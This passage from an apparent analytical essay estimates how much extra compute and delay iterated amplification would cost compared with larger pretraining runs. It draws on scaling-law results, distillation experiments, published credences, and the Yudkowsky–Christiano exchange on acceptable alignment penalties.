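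The newest estimate covers training and inference in one formula. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, used 106 checkpoints of small language models, with 5 million to 901 million parameters, on eight fairly simple tasks. They measured success as the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. In one version of their formula, the loss on a task is

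L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β + G / k^γ

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. More attempts shrink only the last term, which equals G for a single attempt and approaches zero as k grows. Repeated attempts can therefore replace at most the amount of training that would lower the loss by G. After that, only a larger model or more training data would help, so the rate in effect gets worse and worse.

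The measure also favors inference, because it counts a task as solved if any attempt is right and ignores the work of identifying the right one. An amplified system has to choose an answer, and choosing may be the hardest part of a task that has no built-in check.

Roberts and colleagues concluded that developers who plan to sample from a model many times should train a smaller model on much more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. For amplification, halving the size of X and doubling its training text would leave pretraining compute unchanged but halve the compute for every call. The advantage remained after fine-tuning in their experiments, although models trained this way were harder to fine-tune. That could be a problem for iterated amplification, which fine-tunes X in every round.

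### A budget for a tenfold gain

Suppose a developer has trained the hypothetical 100-billion-parameter model with 10²⁵ FLOP and wants the capability that a run ten times as large would give. Enlarging the run takes another 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. By Ord's rule, an amplification factor of 30 should be enough to produce answers at that level. If the developer generates 100 billion tokens of targets and trains on them once, the round takes

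- generation: 2 × 10¹¹ × 10¹¹ × 30 = 6 × 10²³ FLOP
- learning: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹¹ = 6 × 10²² FLOP

The total is 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than 1% of the larger run's compute. If that one round were enough, iterated amplification would have a large negative overhead.

With 100 rounds, the total rises to 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 73% of the compute for enlarging the pretraining run, but amplification would probably need more chip time. If chips reach 5% of their peak speed in generation and 40% in training, as in the earlier example, each round takes about 5% as much chip time as the larger run. On the same chips, amplification would then take longer than the larger run beyond 18 rounds, and more than five times as long at 100.

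The number of rounds needed depends on how much of the gain from amplification distillation preserves. Under Ord's rule, an amplification factor of 30 is equivalent to about 1.03 orders of magnitude more pretraining compute. The table assumes that distillation preserves a fixed share of this gain in each round and that amplification is equally effective in every round.

| Share of the gain kept | Rounds for a tenfold gain | Total compute | Compared with the larger run |
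|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.7% |
| 50% | 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.5% |
| 10% | 10 | 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 7% |
| 1% | 97 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 71% |

By this estimate, distillation could lose 90% of the gain in every round and iterated amplification would still take far less compute than a larger pretraining run. Gains that shrink from round to round are a greater danger. If X keeps half of the first gain and each later gain is half the one before, a tenfold improvement takes five rounds. If X keeps only 40% of the first gain and later gains halve in the same way, the improvement never exceeds 6.7-fold, however many rounds follow.

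In the mathematics experiments by Wu, Wang and colleagues, the distilled 4-billion-parameter model kept about 72% of the gain from ten refinements (6.1 of 8.5 percentage points). This result is encouraging for a single stage of distillation, but it comes from short competition problems, and percentage points on a test don't convert neatly into orders of magnitude of pretraining.

### Whether a small amount of training can hold the gain

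The exchange rate compares an amplified system with a larger model. It does not show that the original model can learn the amplified system's ability from 100 billion tokens. In the budget above, this learning takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, or 0.6% of X's pretraining compute, yet X is supposed to become as capable as a model with ten times the pretraining compute.

Jones's experiments suggest that this may be far too optimistic. His players had already learned through AlphaZero's cycle of amplification and distillation. A player needed about 18 times as much training compute to play equally well without a 30-fold search. If X followed the same pattern, distillation would need at least as much compute as the larger pretraining run, so amplification would save no compute.

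Repeating the calculation gives another reason for doubt. After three perfect rounds, the developer would have used a total of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and X would match a model trained with 10²⁸ FLOP, still with 100 billion parameters. A network of fixed size almost certainly can't keep absorbing such gains, so X would either keep a smaller share of them or have to grow.

Language models offer some evidence for a middle position. Developers routinely give small models much of a larger model's reasoning ability with very little training, as Microsoft did with Phi-4-reasoning, but in those cases the larger model already existed. The figure for a tenfold gain could be anywhere between the 0.7% in the table and the full compute of a larger run.

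The result also depends on the choice of competitor. A rival can distil long reasoning into its models as well as pretrain larger ones. If the rival's 10²⁶ FLOP already include the gains from distillation, the compute for amplification has to be added to a budget of the same size. Each round then adds 0.66%, and the 10% allowance covers 15 rounds.

### Savings after training

A distilled X would also save compute each time someone used it, because it would stay the same size. When developers enlarge a pretraining run tenfold, they usually make the model about three times as large, as Ord notes, so each answer takes about three times as much compute.

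Skipping distillation and running the amplified system for every user would take 30 times as much compute per answer. One round of distillation would have saved as much compute as it used after about 114 billion tokens of answers, or 114 million answers of 1,000 tokens. A widely used model would pass that point quickly, and Ord reports that commercial frontier models usually use more compute in deployment than in training.

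### Published guesses about the penalty

Few people have put numbers on how far behind iterated amplification would be. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* did so in 2019. The commenter imagined that OpenAI had a budget of $10 million a year and would need X years to build artificial general intelligence as fast as it could, then asked how long it would take to build an aligned version with iterated amplification if the rest of the world stayed the same.

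| Time needed, compared with the unrestricted project | Commenter's credence that it would take no longer |
|---|---|
| 1.0 times | 0.1% |
| 1.1 times | 3% |
| 1.2 times | 3% |
| 1.5 times | 4% |
| 2 times | 5% |
| 5 times | 10% |
| 10 times | 30% |
| 100 times | 60% |

The commenter gave a 3% chance that the delay would be no more than 10%, and a 40% chance that the project would take more than 100 times as long or never succeed. Interpolating between the last two rows gives a median of about 46 times as long.

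These credences apply to a narrow version of the method, in which the distillation steps use only supervised learning and whatever makes it safe. The commenter said this version might leave out the most promising directions. The commenter was pessimistic mostly because they expected the best system built with unrestricted learning to be much stronger than one built with the kinds of learning people could trust. This was a prior, and the commenter knew of no strong evidence either way. The pessimism had little to do with trees of subquestions or the compute for generating targets. In an earlier post, Christiano had given the basic strategy a chance, perhaps as high as 50%, of eventually being able to train state-of-the-art agents safely.

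The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had raised a related objection a year earlier in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018). He argued that imitating people exactly would avoid many of the dangers of reinforcement learning but would require an extremely powerful AI. Copying a Go master's style closely enough to fool a scholar is harder than beating the master, because the imitator needs all of the master's abilities as well as its own. A developer who waited for a perfect imitator might therefore finish long after someone else had built a dangerous system.

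Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said his approach did not rely on it. He was willing to use imitators that made many mistakes, as long as they weren't pursuing harmful goals. To prevent that, he hoped to use a more capable overseer that could examine the model's internal workings, and methods for finding situations in which the model might behave badly. This avoids the compute and time needed for perfect imitation, but less accurate imitators need more amplification to reach the same competence, and the overseer's examinations take compute that neither of the budgets above includes.

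Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed how large a penalty would be tolerable. Yudkowsky had understood an earlier version of the scheme to involve training a million different predictors and checking them against one another, which would multiply the compute by a million. Christiano said he had offered it only as one possible approach and had since become pessimistic about it. Yudkowsky wanted a slowdown closer to 20 to 1 than to a million to 1. Christiano was stricter and thought even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed". Scoring every rollout with a c of 10 multiplies training compute by five, which is half that tenfold penalty.

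### Turning overhead into delay

A developer that needs more compute than its rivals can wait for better algorithms to close the gap. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly algorithms improve in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. They then used three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe, to estimate how much capability rises with compute alone. The improvement in frontier models that compute did not explain implied that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold each year.

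If the ordinary route would take one unit of compute and amplification takes M units, the delay in years is

ln M / ln 6

For M = 2 this is 0.39 years, or about five months. Ho and colleagues' alternative measure, which follows the models with the most efficient algorithms, gives a ninefold fall each year. The table also includes the threefold rate that Epoch AI used to estimate the longest sensible training run.

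| Compute compared with the ordinary route | Delay at 3-fold a year | Delay at 6-fold a year | Delay at 9-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 32 days | 19 days | 16 days |
| 2 times | 8 months | 5 months | 4 months |
| 5 times | 18 months | 11 months | 9 months |
| 10 times | 25 months | 15 months | 13 months |
| 20 times | 33 months | 20 months | 16 months |
| 1 million times | 12.6 years | 7.7 years | 6.3 years |

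Christiano's 10% goal therefore corresponds to less than three weeks at the central rate. Scoring a tenth of the rollouts at c = 3 would take about 23 days, and scoring all of them at c = 10 would take about 11 months.

The sixfold rate is very uncertain. It depends heavily on which Llama family Ho and colleagues used, and their full range runs from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement each year. A factor of two would take about two months to make up at the 50-fold rate, but waiting would never help if there were no improvement. They also assumed that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large runs, which they lacked the data to test. The conversion works only if better algorithms help amplification as much as they help ordinary training.

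The delay is shorter if the developer's compute keeps growing along with everyone else's. On Ho and colleagues' scale, halving a model's training compute lowers its capability by about 0.12 units. The frontier advanced by 0.55 units a year, so a developer that always needed twice the compute would trail by about two and a half months. That is still a serious disadvantage when competitors are closely matched. The ten most capable models in their data were within about 0.2 units of one another, a gap that a 3.3-fold difference in compute would produce.

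A rich developer could pay for the extra compute instead of waiting. At the earlier price of $200 million for 10²⁶ FLOP, doubling the compute would add $200 million to the cost of the training run. But the developer would still need time for the successive rounds, however much it spent.

The 2019 commenter's multiples can't go in the same table because they apply to total development time, not compute. At the sixfold rate, needing ten times the compute delays a project by about 15 months, but taking ten times as long makes a five-year project take 50. Yudkowsky's guess was much smaller, that the combined added difficulties of alignment could very plausibly add two years to development. At the sixfold rate, a rival's two-year lead is equivalent to a 36-fold advantage in compute, far more than the penalty from scoring every rollout at c = 10.
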